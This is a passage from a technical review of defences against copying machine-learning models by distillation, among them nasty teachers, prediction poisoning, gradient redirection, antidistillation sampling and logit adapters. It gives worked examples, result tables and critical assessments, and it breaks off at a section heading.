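At a temperature of 1, the outputs look almost identical. At 4, the CMI is about 20 times as high, and at higher temperatures it falls as all the probabilities become nearly equal. Ye and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in an ordinary ResNet-50, where the CMI for three randomly chosen classes peaked at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4.

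They therefore trained the teacher to keep the CMI low at whichever temperature made it highest:

L = E[CE(y, q_x)] + λ Σ_y P(y) max_T I_y(T)

Here P(y) is the share of inputs in class y, I_y(T) is the CMI for that class at temperature T, and λ is the weight on the whole term. The term uses a separate worst temperature for each class, since a copier could also soften each class by a different amount.

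Finding an exact maximum at every training step would be difficult, so Ye and colleagues approximated it. They calculated the CMI at N randomly chosen temperatures and combined the values like this:

(1/ω) log [ (1/N) Σ_i exp(ω I_i) ]

In this formula, ω controls how strongly the largest value dominates the result. For values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and an ω of 20, the result is 0.445, much closer to the maximum of 0.5 than to the average of 0.267. The class averages change as the network learns, so training alternates between updating the averages and updating the network.

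If training reduced the CMI to zero, the teacher would produce the same output for every photograph of a dog. The student's target would then depend only on the true class, as it does in label smoothing, a common technique that needs no teacher. Label smoothing takes a small share of the probability from the correct class and divides it equally among all the classes. With three classes and a share of 0.1, the target for every dog photograph is (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). The teacher's outputs could still show that dogs look more like wolves than like trucks on average, but not how one photograph of a dog differs from another.

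### The test for "undistillable"

Ye and colleagues took their criterion from *Markov Knowledge Distillation* (Yang and Ye, 2024), which had presented a method that made nasty teachers useful to copiers again. Under this criterion, a teacher is distillable if at least one distillation method produces a student more accurate than the same network trained with label smoothing. The reasoning is that distillation turns into label smoothing as the temperature rises without limit, so a copier that can't do better than label smoothing gains nothing from the teacher's probabilities.

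This is a demanding standard in one respect, because it covers every possible method, including those nobody has invented. Experiments can disprove the claim but can't prove it, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof. They tested seven methods on eight pairs of teacher and student. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy in each case:

| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Label smoothing, no teacher | Best copy, nasty teacher | Best copy, low-CMI teacher |
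|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | VGG11 | 71.94% | 73.44% | 71.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65% | 72.83% | 72.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | VGG11 | 71.94% | 72.03% | 71.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 78.76% | 79.26% | 78.64% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 63.56% | 64.67% | 63.28% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61% | 61.55% | 60.58% |
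| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 70.89% | not tested | 70.69% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | MobileNetV2 | 70.93% | not tested | 70.86% |

None of the 56 copies of low-CMI teachers beat label smoothing, but every nasty teacher had at least one copy that did. Six other defences also failed to stop at least one copy from beating it. The low-CMI teachers were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, for example, a ResNet-34's accuracy rose from 73.31% to 73.69%.

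However, the best copies missed the standard by only 0.03 to 0.28 percentage points, and repeated runs of the same experiment can differ by more than that. For one of the closest cases, Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random starts, and the copy was worse each time, by 0.09 to 0.27 points. The shortfall is therefore less likely to be due to chance for that pair and method.

The choice of baseline is a bigger concern. Ye and colleagues tried 13 strengths of label smoothing and chose one that gave a higher accuracy than all the copies. They presumably meant the copies of their own teachers, since copies of other teachers beat it. This choice partly predetermines the result, and the gaps are small enough that it could affect whether a teacher passes. The copier had a similar advantage, since the table reports the best of seven methods.

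A model that passes the test can also still be copied well. The best ResNet-18 copy of the low-CMI ResNet-50 was 78.64% accurate, almost the same as the teacher's 78.72%. The student had all the correct labels and could learn the task without the teacher, so the teacher's outputs added little. Even the best copies of the nasty teachers beat label smoothing by at most 1.5 percentage points. A copier without labels, however, could get them from the teacher's top answers, which a low CMI doesn't hide.

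The results also help explain the nasty teacher's early success. With a temperature of 4, ordinary distillation from a nasty VGG16 gave ShuffleNetV2 an accuracy of 72.44%, just below its accuracy with label smoothing. Two other methods left the same student at about 6%. These teachers were different from Ma and colleagues', but the wide range suggests that whether a student collapses depends heavily on how the copier trains it.

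They also cast some doubt on the recovery reported in 2022. Flattening a teacher's outputs completely and adding the true labels gives the same targets as label smoothing. Jandial and colleagues compared their students only with networks trained on plain labels, so some of the improvement may have come from smoothing. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the flattening method didn't beat label smoothing with any of the nasty teachers on CIFAR-100, though it did with one on Tiny-ImageNet.

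False peaks might help an auditor detect copying. According to Ye and colleagues, Keser and Toreyin noted that the peaks carry over from a nasty teacher to its students. Nothing would lead an independently trained model to confuse the same unrelated classes, so shared false peaks could be better evidence of copying than ordinary similarity. A low-CMI teacher provides no such evidence, because its outputs contain little beyond the label.

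*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) later applied CMI to language models by transforming the teacher's logits.

### Training against a simulated copier

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, made the copier part of the training. They trained a replacement for the original model together with a proxy student, which stands in for the unknown copier's model. The replacement tries to agree with the original on normal images while staying hard for the proxy to imitate:

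min over d, max over s: E[ℓ(f(x), d(x))] − λ E[D(s(x′), d(x′))]

The original model is f, its replacement is d and the proxy student is s. The loss ℓ combines the true labels with the original model's probabilities, as in ordinary distillation. D is the KL divergence between the proxy and the replacement, and λ is the weight on making imitation difficult. The images x come from the developer's training set, and x′ are the same images after the developer has cropped, flipped, distorted, recoloured or turned them grey to resemble what a copier might send.

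Training alternates between the proxy and the replacement. The proxy takes several steps that bring its outputs closer to the replacement's on the altered images. The replacement then takes one step that brings its outputs closer to the original's on normal images and further from the proxy's on altered ones. Cheng and colleagues trained three replacements with different designs and averaged their probabilities to answer each query. They did this because they had found that a copier did best when its model had the same design as the teacher, and no single network can match all three designs.

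The nasty teacher moves away from a fixed twin, but MISLEADER's target keeps moving because the proxy adapts. Its loss still rewards a large divergence, not a copy with low accuracy, so experiments have to show whether one leads to the other. The table gives the accuracy of copies made with and without the defence:

| What the copier used | Dataset | No defence | Best earlier defence tested | MISLEADER |
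|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for generated images | CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 46.6% | 40.7% |
| Probabilities for generated images | CIFAR-100 | 58.7% | 18.0% | 15.3% |
| Top answers for generated images | CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 73.9% | 71.0% |
| Top answers for generated images | CIFAR-100 | 72.6% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Knockoff Nets, with real images | CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 59.2% | 54.9% |
| Knockoff Nets, with real images | CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

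The copies trained on generated images were ResNet-18 networks. The copier who used probabilities followed the method of Truong and colleagues, in which a generator looks for images on which the student and teacher disagree. MISLEADER reduced the accuracy of the copy trained on those images by 47 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 43 on CIFAR-100. Normal customers lost no accuracy, since the averaged model was 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 78.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.9% and 76.7% for the original. Averaging probably explains the improvement, but it requires running three networks for every query.

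A copier can ignore the probabilities, though, and use only the model's top answers. With generated images, the better of the two methods produced a copy that was 87.4% accurate from an undefended CIFAR-10 model. From a defended model, the better copy used top answers alone and was 71.0% accurate. The defence therefore lowers the copy's accuracy by about 16 percentage points when the copier can choose either method. On CIFAR-100 the drop is about 17 points, since top answers gave the better copy there even without a defence. Copying from top answers also took fewer queries, 10 million instead of 200 million on CIFAR-100.

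Cheng and colleagues designed MISLEADER for copiers whose queries look like those of ordinary customers, whereas many earlier defences assumed that copiers would send unusual images. But most results in the table come from tests with generated images. The Knockoff Nets tests are closer to the intended case, and in those MISLEADER lowered the copies' accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. A copier with plenty of real photographs could still collect the model's top answers, which are about 95% correct on CIFAR-10, and train on them as labels.

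The copies in the main tests also used the same three designs as the defence's networks and their proxies, so the results may not carry over to other designs. Cheng and colleagues left copiers who adapt to the defence for future work, but copiers who adapted defeated the nasty teacher.

The paper supports the defence with a theorem about copiers who generate their own images. The theorem sets an upper limit on the difference between a copy's error on generated images and its error on real ones, and this limit rises as the two kinds of image become less alike. Cheng and colleagues argue that averaging different networks makes copying harder by pushing a copier's images further from real ones. The theorem doesn't establish that copying becomes harder, because a higher limit allows a larger difference in error but doesn't cause one.

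All these defences require training a new model, which Ullah and Khojasteh consider a serious practical obstacle. The developer needs the original training data and enough computing power to train on it again, which may be unrealistic for a large model already in service. A defence built into the weights also changes the outputs for every customer, so a developer who wanted to target only suspicious accounts would have to run two models.

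## Changing the probabilities a model returns

A developer can edit a model's probabilities just before the service returns them, without retraining the model. The edit can differ for every query, and the developer can limit it to accounts it suspects of copying.

### The distance budget

These defences try to spoil a copier's training without making the answers useless to everyone else. If p is the true output and p̃ the returned one, the developer looks for the p̃ that does the most harm to the copier's training step, subject to

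Σ_i |p̃_i − p_i| ≤ ε

The distance budget ε limits the sum of the absolute differences between the model's original probabilities and the ones it returns. This sum is twice the total variation, so a budget of 0.6 allows a total variation of up to 0.30. Some versions of this defense also require the top answer to stay the same.

Suppose a student gives three answers equal probability. At a temperature of 1, a training step changes each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own:

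| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Student's step with the true output | 0.367 | −0.133 | −0.233 |
| Returned output | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Student's step with the returned output | 0.167 | −0.233 | 0.067 |

The top answer stays the same and the total variation is 0.30, but the student now raises its logit for answer 3 when it should lower it. The cosine of the angle between the two steps is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, 0.077 / (0.455 × 0.294) = 0.57, so the new step is turned about 55 degrees from the original. It is also shorter, so it makes only 37% as much progress in the original direction.

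Changing the direction of a training step doesn't guarantee a bad copy. If the student kept training on this one output, it would end up returning the probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), which still rank the right answer first. The damage depends on how edits to many outputs combine in the student's weights, which only experiments can show.

### Prediction poisoning and gradient redirection

In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) chose the returned probabilities that turn the student's training update by the largest angle. They measured the angle between changes to the student's weights, not its logits. Since the developer can't see the copier's weights, it calculates the angle on a proxy student. A proxy with random, untrained weights worked best.

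To approximate the solution, the developer checks each extreme output, in which one answer has all the probability, and finds the one that would change the step's direction the most. The developer then moves the true output towards that extreme until the budget is used up.

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, replaced the angle with a simpler target. Their method, gradient redirection, pushes the student's step as far as possible in a direction z that the developer chooses. Each answer k has a value c_k, the distance that training on that answer alone would move the student along z, and the developer maximises

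Σ_k p̃_k c_k

The developer can solve this problem exactly by adding half the budget to the probability of the most valuable answer and subtracting the same total amount from the probabilities of the least valuable ones, starting with the worst.

Applying both methods to the logits in the example, with z pointing directly away from the student's original step, gives:

| Returned output | Total variation | Angle turned | Progress in the original direction |
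|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (0.500, 0.100, 0.400) | 0.30 | 55° | 37% |
| Prediction poisoning (0.467, 0.133, 0.400) | 0.30 | 58° | 29% |
| Gradient redirection (0.400, 0.200, 0.400) | 0.30 | 69° | 13% |

Gradient redirection does the most harm here, but it also leaves answers 1 and 3 tied. With any larger budget, the service would return the wrong top answer.

In their full defence, Mazeika and colleagues used the same z for every query so that the pushes would add up. They also trained the proxy student briefly on the copier's queries. This training improves the defence, but their experiments assumed that the copier sends all its queries before the developer has to answer any.

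Prediction poisoning worked well in its first tests. On handwritten digits, it cut the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1% to 69.8% while lowering the teacher's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the teacher's fell by two points.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 1, the steps turned by an average of 24.9 degrees, less than in the three-answer example, even though Orekondy and colleagues gave the defence the copier's exact weights for this measurement. A turn of that size slows learning but doesn't reverse it. With the maximum budget of 2, the average was 114.7 degrees and the copy got worse as it trained, but a budget that large lets the developer replace an answer entirely.

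### Giving wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, took a different approach. They noticed that copiers often lack images like the teacher's training data and send other images, on which the teacher tends to be less confident. Their defence leaves confident predictions almost unchanged and replaces the rest with the output of a second model, which they trained to be wrong:

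p̃ = (1 − α) p + α m, where α = 1 / (1 + exp(1000 (p_max − τ)))

Here m is the second model's output, p_max is the teacher's highest probability and τ is a threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes the change from the true output to m nearly all-or-nothing. For the true output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a threshold of 0.6 leaves the output unchanged, while a threshold of 0.8 replaces it completely with m. To make this choice more reliable, Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained the teacher to make less confident predictions on unfamiliar images, so the defence needs some retraining.

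The defence gives more wrong answers to honest users with unusual or difficult images. On a set of flower photographs, it cut a copy's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning for a similar loss in the teacher's accuracy. But that loss was about seven percentage points, from 98.2% to about 91%. The extra errors fall on images that the teacher was already unsure about, where users receive a deliberately wrong answer instead of an uncertain one.

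The defence is also weaker when the copier's data matches the teacher's task. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests on bird species, a defence that lowered the teacher's accuracy by one point raised the copy's error by 23 points when the copier sent photographs of other things, and by 13.5 points when the copier sent photographs of birds.

The next table gives the error rates of copies whose makers had suitable photographs, again with a one-point cost to the teacher:

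| Task | No defence | Adaptive misinformation | Prediction poisoning | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0% | 10.4% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5% | 38.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| CUB-200 | 40.3% | 53.8% | 49.6% | 54.1% |

Gradient redirection was best on all three, but the CIFAR-10 copy trained on its outputs was still 83.6% accurate. Small budgets had very little effect. With an average total variation of 0.05, gradient redirection raised the CIFAR-10 copy's error by half a percentage point.

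### Later comparisons

These defences also slow the service down. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues, 2023) timed them on CIFAR-100. An answer took 0.09 milliseconds without a defence, 0.14 with adaptive misinformation, 22 with gradient redirection and 499 with prediction poisoning. Prediction poisoning is so slow because it calculates a separate gradient for each of the 100 classes.

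Khaled and colleagues also proposed a formula that distorts confident outputs without using a proxy student. With a distance budget of 0.9, it raised a CIFAR-100 copy's error from 56.9% to 70.3% while lowering the teacher's accuracy by one point. Gradient redirection raised the error to only 60.8% and prediction poisoning to 60.3%. The formula beat both methods on all five tasks at that one-point loss, but the copiers in these tests always trained on the returned probabilities and never on the top answers alone.

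*Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines changing the returned probabilities with detecting copiers who query the model with images they generated. Three classifiers check each query for traces of image generators, and the service treats the query as malicious if any classifier finds them. It then adds the same number to every probability and rescales the results. Adding 0.5, for example, turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.48, 0.28, 0.24), which keeps the order. If more than half of a user's first 50,000 queries look malicious, the service cuts the user off.

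The table gives the accuracy of copies made with DisGUIDE, the most effective of the seven copying methods they tested:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 88.2% | 63.9% | 57.5% |
| Prediction poisoning | 69.6% | 58.7% | 47.5% |
| Nasty teacher | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.0% |
| Model-Guardian | 14.9% | 9.6% | 14.4% |

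Model-Guardian's lead comes almost entirely from detection. On CIFAR-10, editing every answer without the detector left the copy 61.2% accurate, while using the detector without editing reduced accuracy to 17.9%. Without editing, the detector can only block the copier, which happens after 50,000 of a planned 20 million queries. A copier who spread the queries over thousands of accounts might never reach the limit on any of them, and the classifiers would not detect one who used real photographs.

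The edit is also easy to undo. With K classes and an added number r, the service returns (p_i + r)/(1 + Kr) in place of each original probability p_i. A good classifier often gives its least likely class a probability near zero, so the smallest returned probabilities are close to r/(1 + Kr). A copier can work out r from these and then recover every original probability.

Copiers may be able to reverse more complicated edits too. *QUEEN* (2024) describes the D-DAE attack, in which the copier trains classifiers to recognise which defence a service uses, then trains another network to turn the altered outputs back into normal ones. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *MODELGUARD*, found that earlier editing methods could not effectively stop copiers who adapt in such ways. They reported better protection from their own defence, which chooses edits that maximise the copier's training loss within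 set limits.

### What honest users lose

Changing a model's probabilities can make the service less useful even if the top answer stays the same. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Some users rely on calibration, and Khaled and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that acts only when the model's confidence passes a threshold.

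Model-Guardian's edit would make a 99% prediction among ten classes look like a 25% one. Users who apply a threshold need the probabilities themselves, though Yang and colleagues argue that honest users need only the order of the answers. Their detector wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine images, so the edit would affect some honest users, while defences that edit every answer affect all of them. The distance budget ε limits the error in any one probability to ε/2, so a budget of 0.5 still allows an error of 0.25.

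A model's probabilities may be poorly calibrated even before they are edited. Ullah and Khojasteh point out that accurate classifiers tend to be severely overconfident. A customer can correct for steady overconfidence by comparing past predictions with the results, but correcting for edits that vary from query to query is much harder.

### Copying from the top answer alone

Edits that keep the top answer have the same weakness as the nasty teacher, because a copier can train on the top answers alone. How much accuracy the copier loses by doing so depends on the task. Orekondy and colleagues found that, with no defence in place, training on top answers alone lowered a copy's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 23.4 points on CUB-200, which has 200 classes. Edits of this kind can't reduce accuracy by more than these amounts if the copier is willing to switch to top answers.

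Ullah and Khojasteh's ADS-C uses a proxy student to estimate which classes would mislead a copier, then raises their probabilities as far as it can without changing the top answer. The limit has to vary between predictions because much smaller adjustments change the top answer in some than in others. When they applied one fixed strength to every CIFAR-100 image, the teacher lost 12.2 points of accuracy and the copy lost only 5.9.

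With a separate limit for each image, the teacher lost no accuracy. Copies trained on the edited probabilities lost 17.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10. Training on the top answers instead recovered 17.1 and 29.7 points, so those copies lost only about 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and nothing on CIFAR-10.

A defence can protect a model better if it sometimes changes the top answer. Prediction poisoning without the top-answer rule lowered a CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy by nine points even when the copier used only top answers. With the rule, the copier could recover up to all of the copy's original accuracy. The extra protection comes from returning wrong answers, which honest users also receive.

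### Transforming a language model's logits

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* takes the idea of turning the student's step and applies it to next-token predictions. The method multiplies the teacher's logits by a matrix M before the service returns them. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full matrix would have ten billion entries, so the researchers built M by adding the product of two thin matrices to the identity matrix, which alone would leave the logits unchanged. They set the shorter side of each thin matrix to 32, so the two together would have 6.4 million entries.

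They trained the matrix with this loss:

L = CE(y, softmax(Mz)) + λ cos(g, g′)

The first term keeps the correct next token likely. In the second, g is the gradient that a proxy student would get from the original logits z, and g′ is the one it would get from the transformed logits. Lowering the cosine between g and g′ turns the student's step away from the direction it would take with the original logits. In one training run, the cosine settled at about −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees.

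The stated aim is to lower the conditional mutual information, which here measures how much the logits reveal about the preceding text beyond what the correct next token reveals. The paper proves that multiplying the logits by a matrix can't raise this quantity. But the multiplication may not lower it either, because an invertible matrix preserves all the information, and an identity matrix plus a small correction is usually invertible. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof linking the angle to the conditional mutual information.

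They protected Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then distilled smaller models from the same families with four methods, including forward and reverse KL. The students also learned from correct worked solutions. The table shows the best of the four methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH-500, a harder set:

| Task | Student | Solutions only | Best copy, original logits | Best copy, transformed logits |
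|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4% | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 63.8% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.5% | 41.2% | 37.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.9% | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% | 25.8% | 23.6% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 52.6% | 46.6% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.8% | 34.4% | 29.6% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.8% | 25.8% | 19.8% |

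Five more students were tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which brings the total to 13 cases. In nine of them, the best copy from transformed logits did worse than a student trained without the logits. Those nine results probably overstate the harm, because the researchers tuned each distillation method on the original logits and kept the same settings for the transformed ones. A copier who noticed the problem could reduce the weight on the teacher's logits, and with a weight of zero would match the "solutions only" column.

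The teacher's own accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 53.8% to 50.4%, while the students' accuracy fell by an average of 5.6 points. Ullah and Khojasteh suggest judging a defence by how many points the copy loses for each point the teacher loses, because a defence with a ratio of one is no better than offering a worse model. Here the ratio is about 1.6.

The MMLU results also show how much a copier can learn without logits. MMLU has no worked solutions, so the researchers had the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, write the training text for the Qwen students, including those that didn't see its logits. Adding the original logits raised the students' scores by only 1.4 to 2.7 points, so a copier who trains on the text alone loses no more than that.

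*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) assumes that copiers see only text, not token probabilities, as is common with commercial services. Transforming the logits could affect such a copier only by changing the model's text. The experiments on the logit transformation did not test copies made from the protected teacher's text.

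## Changing how a language model samples its text

A developer can make a model's text worse training material by changing the probabilities from which the software draws each token. Unlike editing the probabilities that a service reports, this affects copiers who receive only text. Customers read the same text, so the changes have to leave it useful.

These defences mostly target reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. A student model can learn more from a trace than from an answer alone, and the developer can alter much of the trace while keeping the answer correct.

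### Choosing tokens that would harm a student

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed favouring tokens that have high probability under the teacher but would make a student trained on them worse. As in prediction poisoning, the developer estimates this harm using a proxy student.

The estimate starts with a loss, ℓ, that measures how badly the proxy performs on a task the developer wants to protect. Savani and colleagues used the negative log-probability that the proxy assigns to a fixed set of texts, such as worked answers to reasoning problems. In principle, the developer could train the proxy for one small step on each token the teacher might write next and measure how much ℓ rises. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would take 100,000 training steps and 100,000 evaluations of ℓ for every token the teacher writes.

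A shortcut avoids this. For a very small training step, the rise in ℓ is proportional to

Δ(x) = ⟨g, ∇ log P_θ(x)⟩

Here θ stands for the proxy's weights, and P_θ(x) is the probability the proxy gives to token x. The gradient of the loss ℓ, written g, is the direction of weight change that raises ℓ fastest. Training on x moves the weights in the direction ∇ log P_θ(x). The inner product of the two gradients is positive when training on x would make the proxy worse.

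The same inner product is also the rate at which log P_θ(x) rises as the weights move along g. The developer can therefore calculate g once, save a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved a small distance ε along g, and compare the two copies:

Δ(x) ≈ [log P_θ+εg(x) − log P_θ(x)] / ε

Running each copy of the network once (a forward pass) gives Δ for the whole vocabulary. The second copy is a slightly damaged proxy, and the harmful tokens are those that are more probable under it than under the undamaged copy. Savani and colleagues set ε to 0.0001. Rounding errors would hide the difference between the copies if ε were much smaller, and the approximation would fail if it were much larger.

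The software then draws the next token from the adjusted distribution

q(x) = (1/Z) exp[ log p(x)/T + λΔ(x) ]

where p is the teacher's original distribution, T is the temperature, λ sets the strength of the defence and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Savani and colleagues call Δ a penalty, although a higher value makes a token more likely. Each penalty belongs to one token, so the teacher and the proxy need the same vocabulary. The copier's model can use a different one.

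### The divergence behind the formula

Savani and colleagues add the penalty to the log-probabilities directly, but at a temperature of 1 the same formula follows from a trade-off between harm and divergence. Suppose the developer wants a distribution q with a high expected penalty that stays close to p, and so maximises

λ Σ_x q(x)Δ(x) − KL(q‖p)

Let q* be the adjusted distribution, p(x) exp(λΔ(x))/Z. Taking logarithms gives λΔ(x) = log[q*(x)/p(x)] + log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

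log Z − KL(q‖q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is smallest when q equals q*, so q* is the best choice. No other distribution with the same or lower KL(q‖p) has a higher expected penalty. The same argument holds at other temperatures if p is the distribution after the temperature is applied.

In the following invented case, the ratio λ/ε is 100, so the software multiplies each difference in log-probability by 100:

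| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's original probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Proxy's probability | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Damaged proxy's probability | 0.396 | 0.404 | 0.200 |
| Weighted penalty, λΔ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original probability × exp(λΔ) | 0.221 | 0.815 | 0.100 |
| Adjusted probability | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The numbers in the fifth row add up to Z = 1.136, and dividing by Z gives the last row. Token B replaces token A as the most likely choice. The next table compares the adjusted distribution with doing nothing and with always writing token B:

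| Distribution | Expected weighted penalty | KL from the original | Penalty minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Adjusted | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Always token B | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

Always writing B would harm the proxy most, but it would produce three times the divergence. The adjustment stops where more harm would no longer justify the extra divergence.

Like reverse KL, KL(adjusted‖original) mainly penalises raising the probability of tokens that are very unlikely under the original, and these tokens make text read badly. A token with an original probability of one in a million and a weighted penalty of 1 would still appear only about two or three times in a million. This protection fails when λ is large. A weighted penalty of 14 multiplies a token's weight by about 1.2 million, which would make the same token one of the most likely choices.

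The result also applies to one token at a time and does not account for how a token changes the text that follows. Δ predicts the effect of a single tiny training step, but a real student takes many steps on whole traces. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether students actually get worse.

### Testing it on a separate student

Savani and colleagues' teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Their proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and their student was Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from another model family. They generated traces for the maths tests GSM8K and MATH at several values of λ, trained a student on each set and compared the results with those from simply raising the sampling temperature.

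With the penalties, the teacher could keep about 70% accuracy while its traces left the student less accurate than before distillation. Raising the temperature until the student's accuracy fell that far cut the teacher's to 20%. For the same loss in the teacher's accuracy, the penalties therefore reduced the student's accuracy far more than raising the temperature did, even though the developer had calculated them on a different model.

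However, accuracy measures only the final answer, and the published traces include badly garbled reasoning that still ends in a solution. With antidistillation sampling set so that the teacher was right 82% of the time, its reasoning on a question about saving for a wallet read almost normally. At 70.8% accuracy, its reasoning about a painter's sales consisted of unrelated words and a statement that it handled only a certain kind of software request, followed by the solution. When a teacher with almost the same accuracy was sampled at high temperature instead, the trace was still readable but mixed up the numbers of large and small paintings. At 28.4% accuracy, antidistillation sampling produced long runs of fragments in several languages, followed by the right answer.

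Students trained on traces like the last two may do badly mainly because the traces contain so little usable reasoning. That would still hinder a copier, but it would also make the reasoning useless to a customer who wanted to check it. A copier can also easily notice such text and discard it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats detectability as part of the design of an antidistillation method.

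### Training the change into the model

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALA, a method that leaves the teacher's weights frozen and trains a small extra network, or adapter, to add a correction to each logit. CALA needs the proxy only while the adapter trains, not during sampling. The developer can scale the correction from zero, which restores the original teacher, to full strength.

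The adapter's training loss contains three divergences:

- KL(original‖adapted) keeps the adapter from suppressing tokens that the original teacher favours. This is the opposite direction to the KL in antidistillation sampling.
- A JS divergence keeps the adapted distribution compatible with a prediction taken from one of the teacher's middle layers. Dao and colleagues argue that these layers favour smooth, less specialised continuations, which helps the text stay fluent.
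- KL(damaged proxy‖adapted) pulls the adapter towards the predictions of a proxy whose weights have moved slightly in the direction that makes it worse at imitating the teacher's text. Positions where this proxy is uncertain count for more.

Each term covers only the most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, so it doesn't measure probability that moves to other tokens. Dao and colleagues also limit generation to the most likely tokens, which reduces the risk that those other tokens appear.

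The first two terms often pull against the third, so CALA adjusts the third term's weight at every training step. If u is the gradient of the first two terms together and a is the gradient of the third, the weight on a is

max(0, κ − ⟨u, a⟩ / ‖a‖²)

where κ is the least progress along a that the developer will accept. With κ = 1, a ratio of −0.5 means that preserving the text would undo half a unit of progress, and the weight rises to 1.5 to compensate. If the ratio is already above 1, the weight is zero.

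Dao and colleagues used the same teacher and student as Savani and colleagues, with a smaller proxy. The table gives the student's accuracy on GSM8K at four matched levels of teacher accuracy. In the filtered columns, the copier first discarded the 20% of traces that the student's starting model predicted worst:

| Teacher's accuracy | Antidistillation sampling | CALA | Antidistillation sampling, filtered | CALA, filtered |
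|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 59.6% | 56.4% |
| About 84% | 55.7% | 50.8% | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| About 79% | 50.4% | 47.3% | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| About 65% | 38.6% | 34.2% | 41.3% | 44.6% |

Without filtering, CALA lowered the student's accuracy by three to six percentage points more than antidistillation sampling did. Filtering removed that advantage at the two stronger settings. It also raised the accuracy of the strongest CALA teacher's student by ten points, so a fifth of the traces seem to have caused much of the drop in accuracy.

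Stronger settings also hurt the developer's model more than the copy. From the first row to the last, CALA's teacher lost 24.6 points and its unfiltered student lost 21.3. By Ullah and Khojasteh's ratio of the copy's loss to the teacher's, this is slightly worse than offering a less capable model. The mildest setting looks better because it leaves the teacher close to 90%.

CALA's clearer advantage was in fluency. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rated the traces on grammar, coherence, readability and repetition, ignoring the mathematics. CALA scored higher than antidistillation sampling at every setting tested on GSM8K and on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Fluent traces can still be wrong. In a blind check of 50 traces from each method, 36 of CALA's contained strictly valid reasoning, compared with 31 for antidistillation sampling, a difference that could be due to chance.

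The adapter also runs much faster than antidistillation sampling. A batch of answers took 25.8 seconds from the undefended teacher, 31.5 with CALA and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling, which also needed nearly twice the memory. Antidistillation sampling took longer partly because it produced almost twice as many tokens per batch, judging by the reported speeds.

### Rewriting the finished reasoning

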